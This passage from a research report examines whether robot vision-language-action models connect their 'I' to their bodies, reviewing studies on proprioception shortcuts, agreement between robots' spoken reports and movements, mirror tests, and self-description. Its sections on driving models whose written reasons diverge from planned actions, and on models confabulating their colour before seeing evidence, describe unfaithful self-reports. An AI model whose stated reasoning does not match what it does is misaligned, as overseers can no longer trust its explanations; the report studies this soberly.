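The same reliance on readings can make a robot carry on after a failure that its cameras plainly show. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, deliberately caused such failures on a real arm running π0. While the arm was picking up a cup, they closed the gripper too early, so the readings matched those of a successful grasp while the cup stood next to the fingers. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm went on to where it was supposed to put the cup, and in the other 4 it went back. When they replaced the joint readings with zeros, it went on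 in 17 trials and went back in 33.

Only the readings changed, so this is good evidence that they caused the mistake. The effect of removing them is harder to judge. Replacing them with zeros cut success in normal operation from 70% to 40%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the readings contain information that vision can't replace. But zeros are also readings, and a controller trained on real ones could respond as if the robot were in a strange posture. Zhao and colleagues trained their controllers without readings from the start and found hardly any loss in familiar conditions. The drop in the cup task may therefore come partly from the use of zeros.

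*ReViP* calls the broader failure "false completion" and defines it with two variables. Let *d* = 1 when the policy counts as having finished, and *G* = 1 when the images show that the goal is met:

false completion: *d* = 1 and *G* = 0

The paper describes *d* as the robot declaring success, but explains that it is a conceptual indicator based on the robot's actions no longer changing much. The model doesn't output *d*, and π0, as its developers use it, doesn't output text either. False completion therefore refers to the robot's movement, such as an arm stopping over an empty box, and not to a claim that it has delivered anything. Whether a talking robot would also say "I've put the cup in the box" is a separate question.

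For a more systematic test, Li and colleagues built eight simulated tasks in which the object drops from the gripper, swaps places with a similar one, or starts in a new position along with its goal. π0 succeeded in 36% of attempts. Their own model adds a separate VLM that monitors the scene and produces third-person cues such as "Cream cheese is not grasped by the robot arm". The system uses the VLM's internal representation of these cues to strengthen or weaken parts of what the controller receives from its images and instruction. With this addition, success rose to 59%.

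### The moments when vision drops out

Controllers neglect their cameras more at some moments than at others. To find out when, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, trained one policy on images only and another on images and proprioception. The image-only policy then carried out a simulated assembly task, but the other policy took over for ten time steps, choosing movements from the same observations. By shifting this period, the researchers could find out when in the task the second policy made performance worse.

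The switch made little difference during steady movements, such as moving forward. It clearly lowered the success rate at transitions, when the arm had to find the base of the assembly or fit the parts together. The controller most needs an object's position at these moments, and joint readings contain no information about objects.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to training. When a gripper closes, the image changes by only a few pixels, but the reading for the gripper's opening goes from 1 to 0. The network can reduce its error faster by relying on the reading, so the part that processes images learns less. To check this, they froze the image part of the combined policy and trained a new output module on it alone. The resulting policy solved the assembly task in 61% of attempts, compared with about 83% for the policy trained only on images.

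Their remedy weakens the updates to the proprioceptive part of the network during transitions:

new weights = old weights − λ(1 − ρ) · η · gradient

Here ρ is the estimated probability that the robot is in a transition, η is the learning rate and λ sets the overall strength. On the assembly task, the image-only policy succeeded in 82.6% of attempts, the ordinary combined policy in 74.6%, and the combined policy with this remedy in 94.2%. So joint readings help, provided they don't keep the network from learning to use its cameras. Octo, a general robot policy that the paper counts as a VLA, showed the same pattern on a threading task, with success rates of 69%, 57% and 78% respectively. The switching experiment used only small policies trained for single tasks, so the timing still needs confirmation in large VLAs.

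If the timing does carry over, the state that guides the arm may depend mainly on joint readings in mid-reach. When the gripper has to find the cup, that state may depend on both joint readings and vision, or on too little of either. A tester who alters the controller's visual estimate of the cup in mid-reach might see no effect on the movement and wrongly conclude that the controller has no such estimate. The tester therefore has to alter the estimate while the controller is using it.

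### A controller with no position of its own

A sceptic can object that some of these controllers don't need to represent the robot at all. When a controller outputs relative hand movements, the next position of the hand is

*p*(next) = *p*(now) ⊕ Δ*p*

where ⊕ means "moved and turned by". The network supplies only Δ*p*. In the worked example, it could output (0, −0.15) without ever computing that the cup is at 0.20 or that the gripper is at 0.35. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because identical pictures then produce identical movements wherever the hand happens to be. If the hand is always the origin, the network has no need for a variable that stands for it, and there seems to be nothing for "I" to connect to.

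The objection is strongest for controllers that use only wrist cameras. With an outside camera, the cup's place in the picture doesn't determine Δ*p*, so the controller also has to find the gripper, from the picture or from the joint readings. Even with only wrist cameras and no joint readings, the network could estimate the robot's position from the background. Zhao and colleagues mention that moving the robot and table to a new place may require further training, which suggests that the background affects the controller. Testing whether the network contains a position estimate would require probing its internal activity.

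Even if the sceptic is right and the network computes only the gap between hand and object, that gap counts as self-location in the sense used here, which doesn't require a separate representation of the body. The sentence "the cup is just to the right of my gripper" could depend on the same −0.15 that moves the arm. Nothing in the controller would correspond to the word "my", just as the man in Perry's beer example needed no mental equivalent of a pronoun. The way the camera is mounted already determines whose gripper it is, much as the cables determine which arm receives the commands.

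Such a controller can't support a connected report of posture, because ordinary control software underneath the network keeps track of *p*(now) and works out which joints to bend. If the robot says "my elbow is bent", it must have seen the elbow, received output from that software, or continued a familiar pattern of text. Its "I" could be connected in sentences about the cup even if it is unconnected or merely inferred in sentences about its own arm, so a tester who asked only about the arm would miss the connection.

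## Whether the robot's statements about its movement match the movement

Unlike the first three checks, the fourth requires the robot to talk. A tester takes one moment of a task, asks the model which way its gripper is moving or about to move, and compares the answer with the motor command the model produces from the same images and instruction. If the tester asks half a second later, the new camera image may already show which way the gripper moved.

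The tester also needs to know which movement would have been correct, for example from a recorded demonstration. The tester can then measure how often the report is right, how often the movement is right, and how often the two agree. Agreement is the measure relevant to a connected "I", but it means little on its own. If a robot always moves and answers correctly, its words and movements will always agree because both match the world, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

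Whether an answer counts as a report of the robot's movement also depends on the wording of the question. Suppose the arm goes left when it should go right. "Right" is then a false report in answer to "Which way are you moving?" but the correct answer to "Which way should the gripper move?"

### Turning motor commands into words

In the March 2026 preprint *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues present what is, to their knowledge, the first measurement of how well a robot's statements about its movement match the movement. To compare motor commands, which are numbers, with the robot's verbal answers, they wrote a program that converts each command into one of six direction words.

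The program first averages the hand's shift over all the steps of an action chunk, which reduces noise. Suppose the average is (0.10, −0.40, 0.20) in the controller's units, with *x* pointing forward, *y* left and *z* up. These numbers are invented. The program then checks the length of the shift:

√(0.10² + 0.40² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.46

The program leaves out chunks in which the hand barely moves, because their direction would be mostly noise. A later version of the study, *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), sets the minimum movement at 0.15, so this chunk stays in. Finally, the program picks the axis with the largest absolute value. Here that is *y*, and its value is negative, so the label is "right".

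Labeling each movement by its largest axis discards a lot of information. A shift of (0.30, −0.31, 0.29) becomes "right", although the hand moves forward and up almost as far. A robot that answered "forward" would count as contradicting itself. A tester can avoid this by keeping only movements that are clearly larger along one axis than along the others.

### How often unrelated answers agree

Before interpreting an agreement rate, a tester has to know what rate to expect from a robot whose words and movements are unrelated. Let *r* be the share of correct reports, *a* the share of correct movements and *k* the number of directions. If errors in the two are independent and spread evenly over the wrong directions, then

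agreement = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1)

The first term covers trials in which both are right, and the second covers trials in which both happen to be wrong in the same way.

In an invented experiment with 600 trials and six directions, 70% of the reports and 80% of the movements are correct. The formula gives 0.56 + 0.012, or 57.2%, as the agreement rate for two unrelated systems with these accuracies. A 57% agreement rate would therefore not by itself be evidence that the robot has any information about what its arm is doing.

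The 120 trials with wrong movements are much more informative. If the reports are unrelated to the movements, 84 of the reports in these trials will name the correct direction, which is not where the arm is going, and 36 will name a wrong one. A fifth of the 36, about 7, will name the direction in which the arm is moving. This number would usually fall between 2 and 12 by chance. If it were 40, the reports would match the arm's wrong movements far more often than expected by chance, which would suggest a link.

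The two accuracies alone can't show such a link. With the same accuracies of 70% and 80%, the robot could report the actual direction in all 120 wrong movements, which would make overall agreement 90%.

The expected number of 7 depends on the errors being evenly spread, which they may not be. Models often confuse left with right. If every wrong report and every wrong movement were the exact opposite of the correct one, all 36 wrong reports would name the arm's actual direction, even if the reports had no link to the movements. A tester can correct for this by randomly shuffling the reports among trials with the same correct direction and counting the matches again. Repeating this many times shows how many matches the robot's error patterns produce by themselves.

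### Agreement in existing models

In the March preprint, Dalal and colleagues tested three VLAs trained on a mix of robot data and ordinary picture-and-text data to preserve their language ability. The table gives their results for direction, except for the last column, which was calculated for this report by applying the formula above to their accuracies.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct movements | Agreement | Agreement expected if unrelated |
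|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatVLA** | 20.3% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 16.8% |
| **MolmoAct** | 22.6% | 48.3% | 15.5% | 18.9% |
| **Magma** | 27.3% | 28.0% | 17.2% | 18.1% |

The preprint concludes that these models do not synchronize their words and movements internally. Each model's words matched its movements about as often as they would if two unrelated systems had produced them, which fits that conclusion. But this is weak evidence, because none of the three models answered the question much better than chance, which is 16.7% with six directions to choose from. If a model doesn't understand the question, its answers can't show whether its words could draw on the state of its arm.

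The question also asked which direction the end effector (the gripper) should move. It didn't use the word "you" or ask the model to report its own movement. A model that answered correctly but moved in the wrong direction therefore counted as contradicting itself, even though it had answered the question as asked. Because so few answers were correct, this can explain only a small part of the disagreement, but it would be a serious problem with a model that answered well.

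Agreement can also mislead on questions about the gripper. Magma's answers about grasping were right 49.4% of the time and its gripper commands 49.5% of the time, yet the two agreed in only 10.8% of cases. If the question had two possible answers, unrelated systems would agree about half the time, so 10.8% would be far below chance. A fixed habit could produce this result. If a model always answered "closed" and never closed its gripper, its answers and commands would each be right about half the time but would never agree.

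In the later version, Dalal and colleagues measured agreement while the robots carried out tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant of the LIBERO benchmark. They kept only moments when the arm moved in the same direction for several steps in a row. Agreement was 13.2% for MolmoAct, 14.3% for a model with insulated training and 16.8% for VLA-Adapter, a small VLA trained only on robot actions. All three rates are close to chance. The researchers interpreted "left" as left in the camera picture and converted it to the robot's axes, so an answer that meant the robot's own left could count as a contradiction.

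### When robot training removes the answers

VLA-Adapter's agreement may have been low because it could hardly answer questions any more. Dalal and colleagues tested its backbone over the course of robot training on GQA, the picture-question test on which the co-training study had found a similar collapse. The backbone answered 36.4% of the questions correctly before training, 13.5% after 2,500 training steps and 2.3% after 10,000. The score fell even though training changed only a small set of added weights, a common technique for limiting such damage.

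They also compared the backbone's internal activity on text with that of the original VLM, using a similarity score where 1 means the same structure. The score had fallen to 0.34 in the last layer. The loss of answers therefore came with a change in how the network represents text, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to answer in the wrong format.

To prevent this, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the original VLM and penalized every layer of the backbone for drifting from it. They call this anchoring. The anchored model still scored 35.3% on GQA after 10,000 steps and completed 98.4% of the tasks in one part of LIBERO, so robot training doesn't have to destroy a VLM's language ability.

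Disagreement between the robot's words and its movement therefore has at least two possible causes. The words may be unconnected to the movement, or robot training may have removed the robot's ability to put anything it represents into words. A result from the later version suggests that the second can happen. Dalal and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the direction of movement from the backbone's last internal state before the action. For VLA-Adapter, the probe was right 86.0% of the time on tasks like those used to train it. The two tests used different tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, the backbone's internal activity apparently contained information about direction that its answers didn't express.

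A tester should include control questions unrelated to the robot's body, such as which way a toy car in the picture is facing. If the model fails those too, its failure on questions about its arm isn't evidence of whether its "I" is connected to its body.

### Mistakes that come from the picture

Suppose a robot answers well and its reports match its wrong movements far more often than chance allows. A connected "I" could explain the match, but so could a shared visual error. For example, glare might make a cup on the right look as if it were on the left. The arm goes left and the robot reports "left", both because of the glare, although neither the movement nor the report depends on the other or on a state that locates the arm. An onlooker who saw the same picture would make the same mistake.

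This is plausible because the picture alone often determines what a VLA does. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. *LA4VLA* (2026) replaced the camera image with one that matched the opposite movement. Across 100 cases, the arm's movements shifted away from the instructed direction and towards the one the picture implied. If a robot's answers also come from the picture, a misleading picture will make its answers and movements wrong in the same way, and the analysis of wrong movements will count this as a sign of a link between them.

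*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 VLMs as onlookers, with none of them controlling the robot. The models answered multiple-choice questions made from real robot recordings. In some questions, the model saw the scene before and after a movement and had to pick the action that led from one to the other. In others, it was given the first picture and the action and had to pick the resulting picture. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4% overall, and humans scored 95.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

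The benchmark describes actions at three levels: as a goal ("Close the microwave"), as movements along named axes, and as the seven numbers of a motor command. The models had the most trouble with movements along named axes, especially rotations, and this is the level at which a tester asks a robot to describe its movement. Claude Opus 4, for example, picked the right motor command for 71.9% of the movements from one dataset but the right description in words for only 28.6%. The difference may come partly from the answer options, since some of the wrong motor commands had numbers in the wrong positions and might be easy to rule out without looking at the pictures. But a VLA built on such a backbone could have trouble describing its own movement simply because it has trouble describing any movement.

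Bao and colleagues also found that VLMs were better at inferring a past action than at predicting an action's result. Questions asked after the movement are therefore easier for an onlooker to answer, so correct answers to them are weaker evidence of a connected "I". The models did up to 23.8 percentage points better with a camera on the robot than with an external one, so a robot's wrist camera may improve its answers even if they are inferred.

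A tester can exclude visual errors by keeping the picture fixed and letting only the movement vary. An action expert that uses flow matching starts from random numbers, so the same images and instruction can lead to different movements. The tester could find moments when some random starts send the arm left round an obstacle and others send it right, then ask for a report each time. Because the picture is the same each time, it could not cause the reports to change with the movement.

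In models like π0 and π0.5, the action expert cannot affect the words, so this test must be negative even if the words and movement depend on the same earlier estimate of the hand's position. The test is most useful for models whose words can depend on the chosen command.

If a robot's reports match its movements even when it moves wrongly, that can show that its words depend on the command, but not that they depend on the state that locates the arm. *LACY* (2025) includes a model that receives a picture and a pick-and-place action and describes the action in words. If a robot passed each of its commands to such a model, its reports would match even its wrong movements, but the model would describe another robot's command just as well. The speaker with a printout of joint angles is in a similar position, and needs a further assumption about whose angles they are.

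### Training words and movements on the same moment

Developers can make a robot's words and movements agree by training them together. In ordinary mixed training, a model learns words from internet pictures and movements from robot recordings, so nothing penalizes it for answering "left" while the arm goes right. Dalal and colleagues added a third error to the training, next to those for movement and for drifting away from the original VLM:

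total error = movement error + λ₁ × drift + λ₂ × direction-word error

For each recorded moment, the program described above converts the demonstrated movement into a direction word. The model must predict this word from its internal state at the last word of the instruction, just before it produces the movement. By then the model has processed the images and the whole instruction, so it can use this state for both tasks.

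The effect on control was largest in the hardest part of LIBERO-PRO, where objects have swapped positions since training, so a robot that has memorized its movements will reach for the wrong place. VLA-Adapter succeeded in 6.1% of attempts, and the same model with both additions succeeded in 24.4%. With anchoring alone it succeeded in 12.6%, so about a third of the gain came from preserving the original VLM and the rest came with the direction words. In the later version the figures are 2.3% and 22.6%, and training each model five times gave similar averages. On a real arm, the March preprint reports 30% success against 20%, but with 20 trials per model the difference is only two successes.

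Dalal and colleagues then checked whether the meaning of the words mattered. In one control, they swapped the direction words, so forward movements were always labelled "right" and upward ones "left". In another, they used unrelated words, such as "purple" for forward and "music" for right. Both controls still required the model to tell the same six movements apart. Average success on LIBERO-PRO was 71.9% with the correct words, 61.4% with the swapped words and 63.3% with the unrelated words, compared with 61.0% for VLA-Adapter. When object positions were swapped, both controls did about as badly as VLA-Adapter.

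"Purple" did not work as well as "forward", which suggests that the words were more than tags for six classes of movement. What the backbone had learned about "forward" from text and pictures apparently helped it control the arm. So training can use a relation between a word's ordinary meaning and a movement, and a connected "I" would need a similar relation.

Agreement between the model's answers and its movements rose to 78.4%, but training on matched labels could produce the same rate without any connection between the two inside the model. For every moment, the training data gave the same correct answer as both a movement and a word. Two separate parts of the network could each have learned to find that answer in the picture, and they would then agree whenever both were right. The 78.4% rate combines right and wrong movements, so it doesn't show whether the answers still match the movement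 when the movement is wrong.

The training labels also contain no first-person words. The model learns from them to name the direction of the demonstrated movement, which is the direction the arm should move. If the arm moved the wrong way, a model that had learned this perfectly would still name the correct direction, so its statement would not match its movement.

Two copies of the model, trained the same way from different random starting weights, could help separate these explanations. A tester would give both copies the same images and find moments when copy A would move wrongly. If A's words matched copy B's wrong movements as often as its own, shared training and images would be enough to explain the agreement. If A's words matched its own mistakes much more often, they would have to depend on something particular to A. That could still be a quirk in how A processes images, but it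 would be a good reason to look inside the network.

In their March preprint, Dalal and colleagues call agreement a reliable indicator of how good a controller is. They are more careful in the later version, which reports a correlation of 0.51 between agreement and success in a given attempt for the model trained on matched labels, and correlations between −0.18 and 0.10 for the other three models. They state that the 0.51 correlation does not establish that agreement causes success.

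### Whether the stated plan decides the movement

Some VLAs write an embodied chain of thought before they move, so they describe what they are about to do without being asked. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained π0 to alternate between such text and movement. Each text lists the whole plan and the steps already completed, then ends with a line that begins "Now I need to do:". The "I" is part of a fixed template, so only the words after it are informative. On tasks from training, those words were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm did something else. In one case, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese.

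To fix this, the researchers generated up to ten movement sequences for the same plan and simulated the outcome of each. GPT-4o, a separate VLM, then judged whether the final image fulfilled the plan, and the robot carried out the first sequence that passed. This raised success on tasks from training to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar steps, it beat the other methods by up to 15%. The experiments took place in simulation, where the outcome of a movement is easy to compute in advance. A real robot would need a good predictive model of its surroundings.

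Choosing among ten sequences generated from the same plan and starting images can help only if their outcomes differ, so the plan doesn't determine the movement. It does influence the movement, since the version with written plans did much better than π0 without them on the largest set of new combinations. Choosing among sequences also makes the robot's words and movements match more often without changing the network. A robot may therefore reliably do what it has announced because of a separate checker, and a tester should switch such a checker off before measuring agreement.

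*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) gave VLAs corrections that contained a direction, such as "left" or "lower", and the opposite corrections. Publicly released models from five families moved to the correct side in 60.6% of cases and to the correct height in 52.6%, where chance is 50%. A sentence like "I'm moving left" would therefore have had little effect on where these models moved the arm, even if they had written it as their own plan. Models the paper calls enriched reached 80.1% and 87.1%, so VLAs can learn to follow such words.

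Wu and colleagues call a plan faithful if the robot's movements bring about what the plan describes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use the word more strictly, for reasoning that reflects how the model arrived at its action. They distinguish this from functional reasoning, which improves what the robot does. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, since writing a paragraph about the scene might improve the movement that follows even if the reasons in the paragraph play no part in choosing it.

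Their strict definition requires a faithful model to follow its stated decision even when someone changes it. If "keep to the lane" is replaced with "turn right", the model must turn right, and the original picture must not be able to return it to the lane by bypassing the decision. They consider this impractical to train for directly, so they use a weaker requirement that they can score from finished texts. Five checks test whether each text's scene description, justification and decision fit the picture, one another and the planned path. They prove that a faithful model would pass all five if the judge made no mistakes. A model that passes may still be unfaithful, because it can write a consistent text while computing its path without using the text.

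All the experiments concern driving, so the results don't transfer directly to robot arms. A car has no hand to locate and few options on the road, and the texts explain manoeuvres rather than report the state of a body. But the experiments show that a model's reasons and actions can be only loosely related. The researchers compared Alpamayo, a driving VLA, before and after a stage of trial-and-error training in 200 scenes. The planned path often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

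They then trained a smaller VLM, Pinocchio, to perform the five checks, and rewarded a driving model for passing them. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the share of texts that passed all five rose from 27.7% to 61.4% after this training. The share also rose, to 43.4%, in a version of the model rewarded only for accurate paths. Better actions are more likely to fit sensible reasons, so consistency can increase without the reasons gaining any influence on the actions. The version trained for consistency drove slightly less accurately, with an average path error of 4.32 against 4.17.

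To test whether reasons and actions respond to the same events, Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. Even for the model trained for consistency, the planned path responded appropriately in only 31.8% of scenes and the reasoning in 18.2%. The two responded together, for matching reasons, in 7.6%, or five scenes, compared with about three for Alpamayo, so the improvement is too small to rely on. The rates also imply that in at least nine scenes the path responded to the hazard and the reasoning did not, so something other than the written reasons made the car brake or swerve.

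## What the robot says and does when the evidence about itself conflicts

When a robot's words and movements agree, both may come from the same misleading camera image. The fifth check therefore makes the robot's sources of information about its own body conflict. These sources are its cameras, its joint readings, its prompt and the text it has already written, and they normally agree. The tester removes or falsifies one of them and observes which source the words follow and which the movement follows. If the arm acts on the joint readings while the words describe the camera image, the two probably don't depend on the same state. If the words and movement switch sources together from one situation to the next, a shared state becomes much more plausible.

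Two published experiments have manipulated the evidence in this way, but neither tested a VLA. In one, language models steered a simulated figure by choosing from a short list of moves. In the other, the model only described a robot it did not control. The experiments measure how well language models infer facts about a body and which source they rely on when sources disagree.

### A body colour that only a mirror shows

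Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, tested whether a VLM can learn something about its own body from a mirror and act on it. The model steers a humanoid figure through a simulated room and receives pictures from the figure's point of view, which never show the figure's colour directly. The room contains a mirror and three coloured cubes, one of which matches the figure. The model has to find the mirror, work out the figure's colour from the reflection and go to the matching cube.

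At each step, the model receives the current picture, its position and orientation, the number of steps left and a short record of the previous step. It writes a description of the view, its reasoning, a move, a summary and the colour it takes itself to be. It can step forward or backward, turn 30 degrees left or right, or end the episode by choosing a nearby cube. The episode also ends after 100 steps. The simulator moves the figure, so the models never receive joint readings or control a limb. They are VLMs choosing among five discrete actions, which is very different from what a VLA does.

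The experiment has five conditions:

- **Mirror:** the task as described.
- **No mirror:** the same task in a room where nothing shows the figure's colour.
- **False colour:** the mirror is there, but the prompt begins with a false statement such as "You are a red robot."
- **Other figures:** one to six moving figures share the room, and some may have the same colour as the model's own figure.
- **Clutter:** the model explores a room with moving figures and obstacles that partly hide the reflection. It doesn't choose a cube, and its final statement of its own colour counts as the answer.

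Ziliotto and colleagues ran 21 episodes for each model in each condition, 840 in all. Their success rates correspond to these numbers of successful episodes out of 21:

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour | Other figures | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| **Qwen 3.6 Plus** | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
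| **Gemma 4 31B** | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| **Ministral 3 14B** | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Besides success, the researchers measured how long a model took to decide and whether the mirror came into view before it decided, in all episodes and in the successful ones alone. They also recorded whether the model ever stated its true colour and whether it confabulated, their term for claiming a colour before the mirror had come into view.

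### Which differences are larger than chance

The best result, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a success rate of 0.91 with the mirror. Its rate fell to 0.52 without the mirror and to 0.14 with the false colour in the prompt. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* episodes, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference between Claude's rates with and without the mirror is 0.13. The difference itself is 0.38, about three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For rates near 0.5, two counts in the table have to differ by about seven episodes to pass the usual threshold of two standard errors.

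By that standard, the mirror clearly helped Claude, Qwen, both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1's fall from 11 to 4 without the mirror is borderline, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well either way. Claude is the only model whose success clearly fell when the prompt contained a false colour. Qwen's drop from 15 to 9, for example, could be chance.

Claude's 11 successes without a mirror could be luck rather than a sign that something in the room showed its colour. Guessing among three cubes would produce 7 successes on average, and 11 or more about 6% of the time. If eight models were all guessing, at least one would do this well in more than a third of such experiments.

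A low score can also mean that a model never chose a cube. Models are prompted to keep exploring if they are uncertain, so without a mirror, running out of steps is arguably right. An appendix gives success rates for finished episodes only, from which the number of episodes each model finished can be calculated. Without a mirror, seven of the models together finished 95 episodes and chose correctly in 31, or 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Ministral is excluded because the number it finished can't be calculated from a success rate of zero. With the mirror, the same seven models chose correctly in 87 of 127 finished episodes, or 69%, which is good evidence that they used the reflection.

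### Believing the prompt or the mirror

The false-colour condition comes closest to the fifth check, because the mirror and the prompt support different answers. Claude mostly followed the prompt. The mirror came into view in all 21 episodes, but Claude stated its true colour in only 6. In 8 episodes it claimed a wrong colour before seeing the mirror, and it later stated the right one in only 1 of these. The wrong colour was presumably the one in the prompt, but the published results don't include how often Claude named that colour or chose a cube of that colour.

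Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself much more often. It claimed a wrong colour before seeing the mirror in 11 episodes and later stated the right one in all 11. It stated its true colour at some point in 95% of the false-colour episodes but succeeded in only 33%. Ziliotto and colleagues treat such gaps as a dissociation between language and action, in which a model states the right colour but doesn't act on it.

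That may be true of some episodes, but many have simpler explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash never finished 6 of the 14 episodes it failed. Under this measure, a model also gets full credit for naming the right colour once, even if it later changes its answer. Only a short record carries over between steps, so a model can lose the answer before it reaches the cube. Ministral named the right colour in 16 false-colour episodes and succeeded in 5, but it finished only 6 episodes, so most of the gap between naming and success comes from never making a choice.

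Counting only finished episodes also changes the result for the models other than Claude. They chose correctly in 64% of finished episodes in the ordinary mirror condition and 62% in the false-colour condition, so they were about as accurate when the prompt was false, although they finished fewer episodes (85 instead of 109). The comparison is imperfect because the models decide when to stop, and they may stop only when the evidence seems clear.

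In the false-colour condition, Claude's "I" behaved much like an unconnected one, because it followed the prompt even with the mirror in view. The other models behaved more like speakers with an inferred "I" and often preferred the evidence an observer would have used. In both cases, a match between the stated colour and the chosen cube can't show that the "I" is connected to a body, because the model writes its move and its colour in the same answer, after the same reasoning, and the body supplies only a picture and a position.

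### Claims before the evidence

Without a mirror, Claude claimed a colour in all 21 episodes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20. These claims are confabulations, though the prompt may have encouraged them. Even in the room without a mirror, the model's printed task is to identify its colour "using mirror evidence", which implies that there is some.

The figures for early claims in the ordinary mirror condition are less reliable. By the paper's measure, Claude named a colour before the mirror came into view in 13 of 21 episodes. The mirror came into view later in at least 12 of these, and the early claim was wrong in only 3. So at least 9 of the 12 early claims were correct. Guessing among the cubes' colours would get about 4 right on average, and 9 or more less than once in 200 attempts. Claude may have seen part of its reflection before the simulator counted the mirror as visible, in which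 case the measure overstates how often it made up a colour.

In the last two conditions, Ziliotto and colleagues added other figures to test whether a model can identify its own reflection by detecting which figure moves when it moves. But the model gets only one picture per step and a record of one earlier step, so it has little opportunity to compare movements. It might instead rely on where a reflection appears. It could also mistake a figure of the same colour for itself and still choose the right cube.

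In the clutter condition, success fell sharply for most models, which the paper attributes to the partly hidden reflection. But the prompt also changed. It instructs the model to explore the room and observe "distractor robots", and the printed version contains no instruction to work out its own colour. Claude stated its true colour in 10 episodes, each time only at the final step. The models may have done badly partly because the prompt didn't make the task clear.

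### What passing a mirror test shows

Mirror tests come from animal research. In 1970, Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees used a mirror to examine marks on their faces that they couldn't otherwise see. Later studies reported related behaviour in dolphins, elephants and magpies. Ziliotto and colleagues explain that researchers still disagree about what passing means. Some see it as a sign of self-awareness or a concept of oneself. Others think an animal may only match the movements it feels with those it sees, or learn to use the mirror as a tool. Monkeys, for example, have passed after researchers trained them to associate what they saw in the mirror with what they felt.

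Matching felt movement with seen movement is the more modest explanation, but it would be the more interesting result for the question about a robot's "I", because the robot would be using its joint readings or motor commands to decide which body was its own. The models in the MIRROR experiment had no joint readings to match. They could pass by combining what they had learned from text about mirrors with the colour in the picture, as Perry would if he worked out that the man at the end of the aisle was his own reflection.

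"I am red" is also the wrong sentence for testing whether a robot's "I" is connected to the state that moves it. Someone who learns their colour from a mirror can be right about the colour but wrong about whose it is, so the judgement isn't immune to error through misidentification. The robot's joint readings and motor commands also don't include its colour. A perfect score would show that a model is good at inferring facts about its body, which is useful in a robot, but not that its "I" is connected in this way.

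A mirror test could reveal more if it included questions about posture. Suppose a robot faced two screens showing identical arms, one live and one playing a recording of earlier movements. Only the live arm would follow the robot's current movements. If the robot said which arm was its own, and got this wrong whenever someone disturbed its joint readings, its answer would depend on signals from its body. The robot could still be comparing those signals with the picture as an observer would, so this would be only a step towards a connected "I".

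Mirrors can also cause trouble for robots that never speak. The full title of *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) ends with "How a Simple Mirror Breaks Robot Policies". A controller that reached for a reflected cup would have misjudged where the cup was, and a robot could make that mistake even if it never confused its own arm with another.

### A wheeled robot that called itself a drone

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (2025, revised 2026), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues removed sources of evidence on a real robot. The robot, a Mecabot Pro, was about half a metre long and had four wheels, a camera, a laser scanner that measures distances to obstacles, an accelerometer and sensors that track the wheels. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the camera image, the other readings as text and a summary of its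 earlier answers. Each time, it had to state its size, how it was moving, what kind of thing it was and what it could see.

The prompt called the model "a new existing being in a dynamic environment" rather than a robot. The model first answered that it was a "static sensing unit". As the drive went on, it settled on descriptions such as a mobile indoor robot that navigates by itself. Over 657 answers, it averaged 3.27 out of 5 for saying what it was. Without the camera, the average fell to 1.66, and the model repeatedly called itself an "autonomous inspection drone".

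*Embodied Artificial Cognition* (Dellibarda Varela, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, shows one source of the drone answer. In one answer from the test without a camera, the model interpreted an upward acceleration of 10.2 m/s² as a sign that it was jumping or flying. But an accelerometer at rest on the floor reads about 9.8 m/s², because the floor pushes it up against gravity, so the value was nearly normal. A person given a printout of somebody else's sensor readings without any explanation might make the same mistake.

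Readings of the robot's own motion don't seem to have helped the model identify itself. Its average score rose from 3.27 to 3.78 without the wheel data, and to 3.59 without the accelerometer. The score collapsed only when the camera data was removed. One would expect these results if the model was inferring what "I" referred to, since a picture taken from near the floor of a laboratory would help anyone guess what kind of machine took it.

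When Dellibarda Varela replaced the model's usual short summary with a complete record of its past answers and sensor readings, the model began to behave like a speaker with an unconnected "I". It repeated its first answer for more than 600 rounds, even though the new readings contradicted it. In one of these tests, it called itself a "living being (human)" throughout. The same model could therefore base its self-description on the evidence or on its own earlier words, depending on how much text it had to read.

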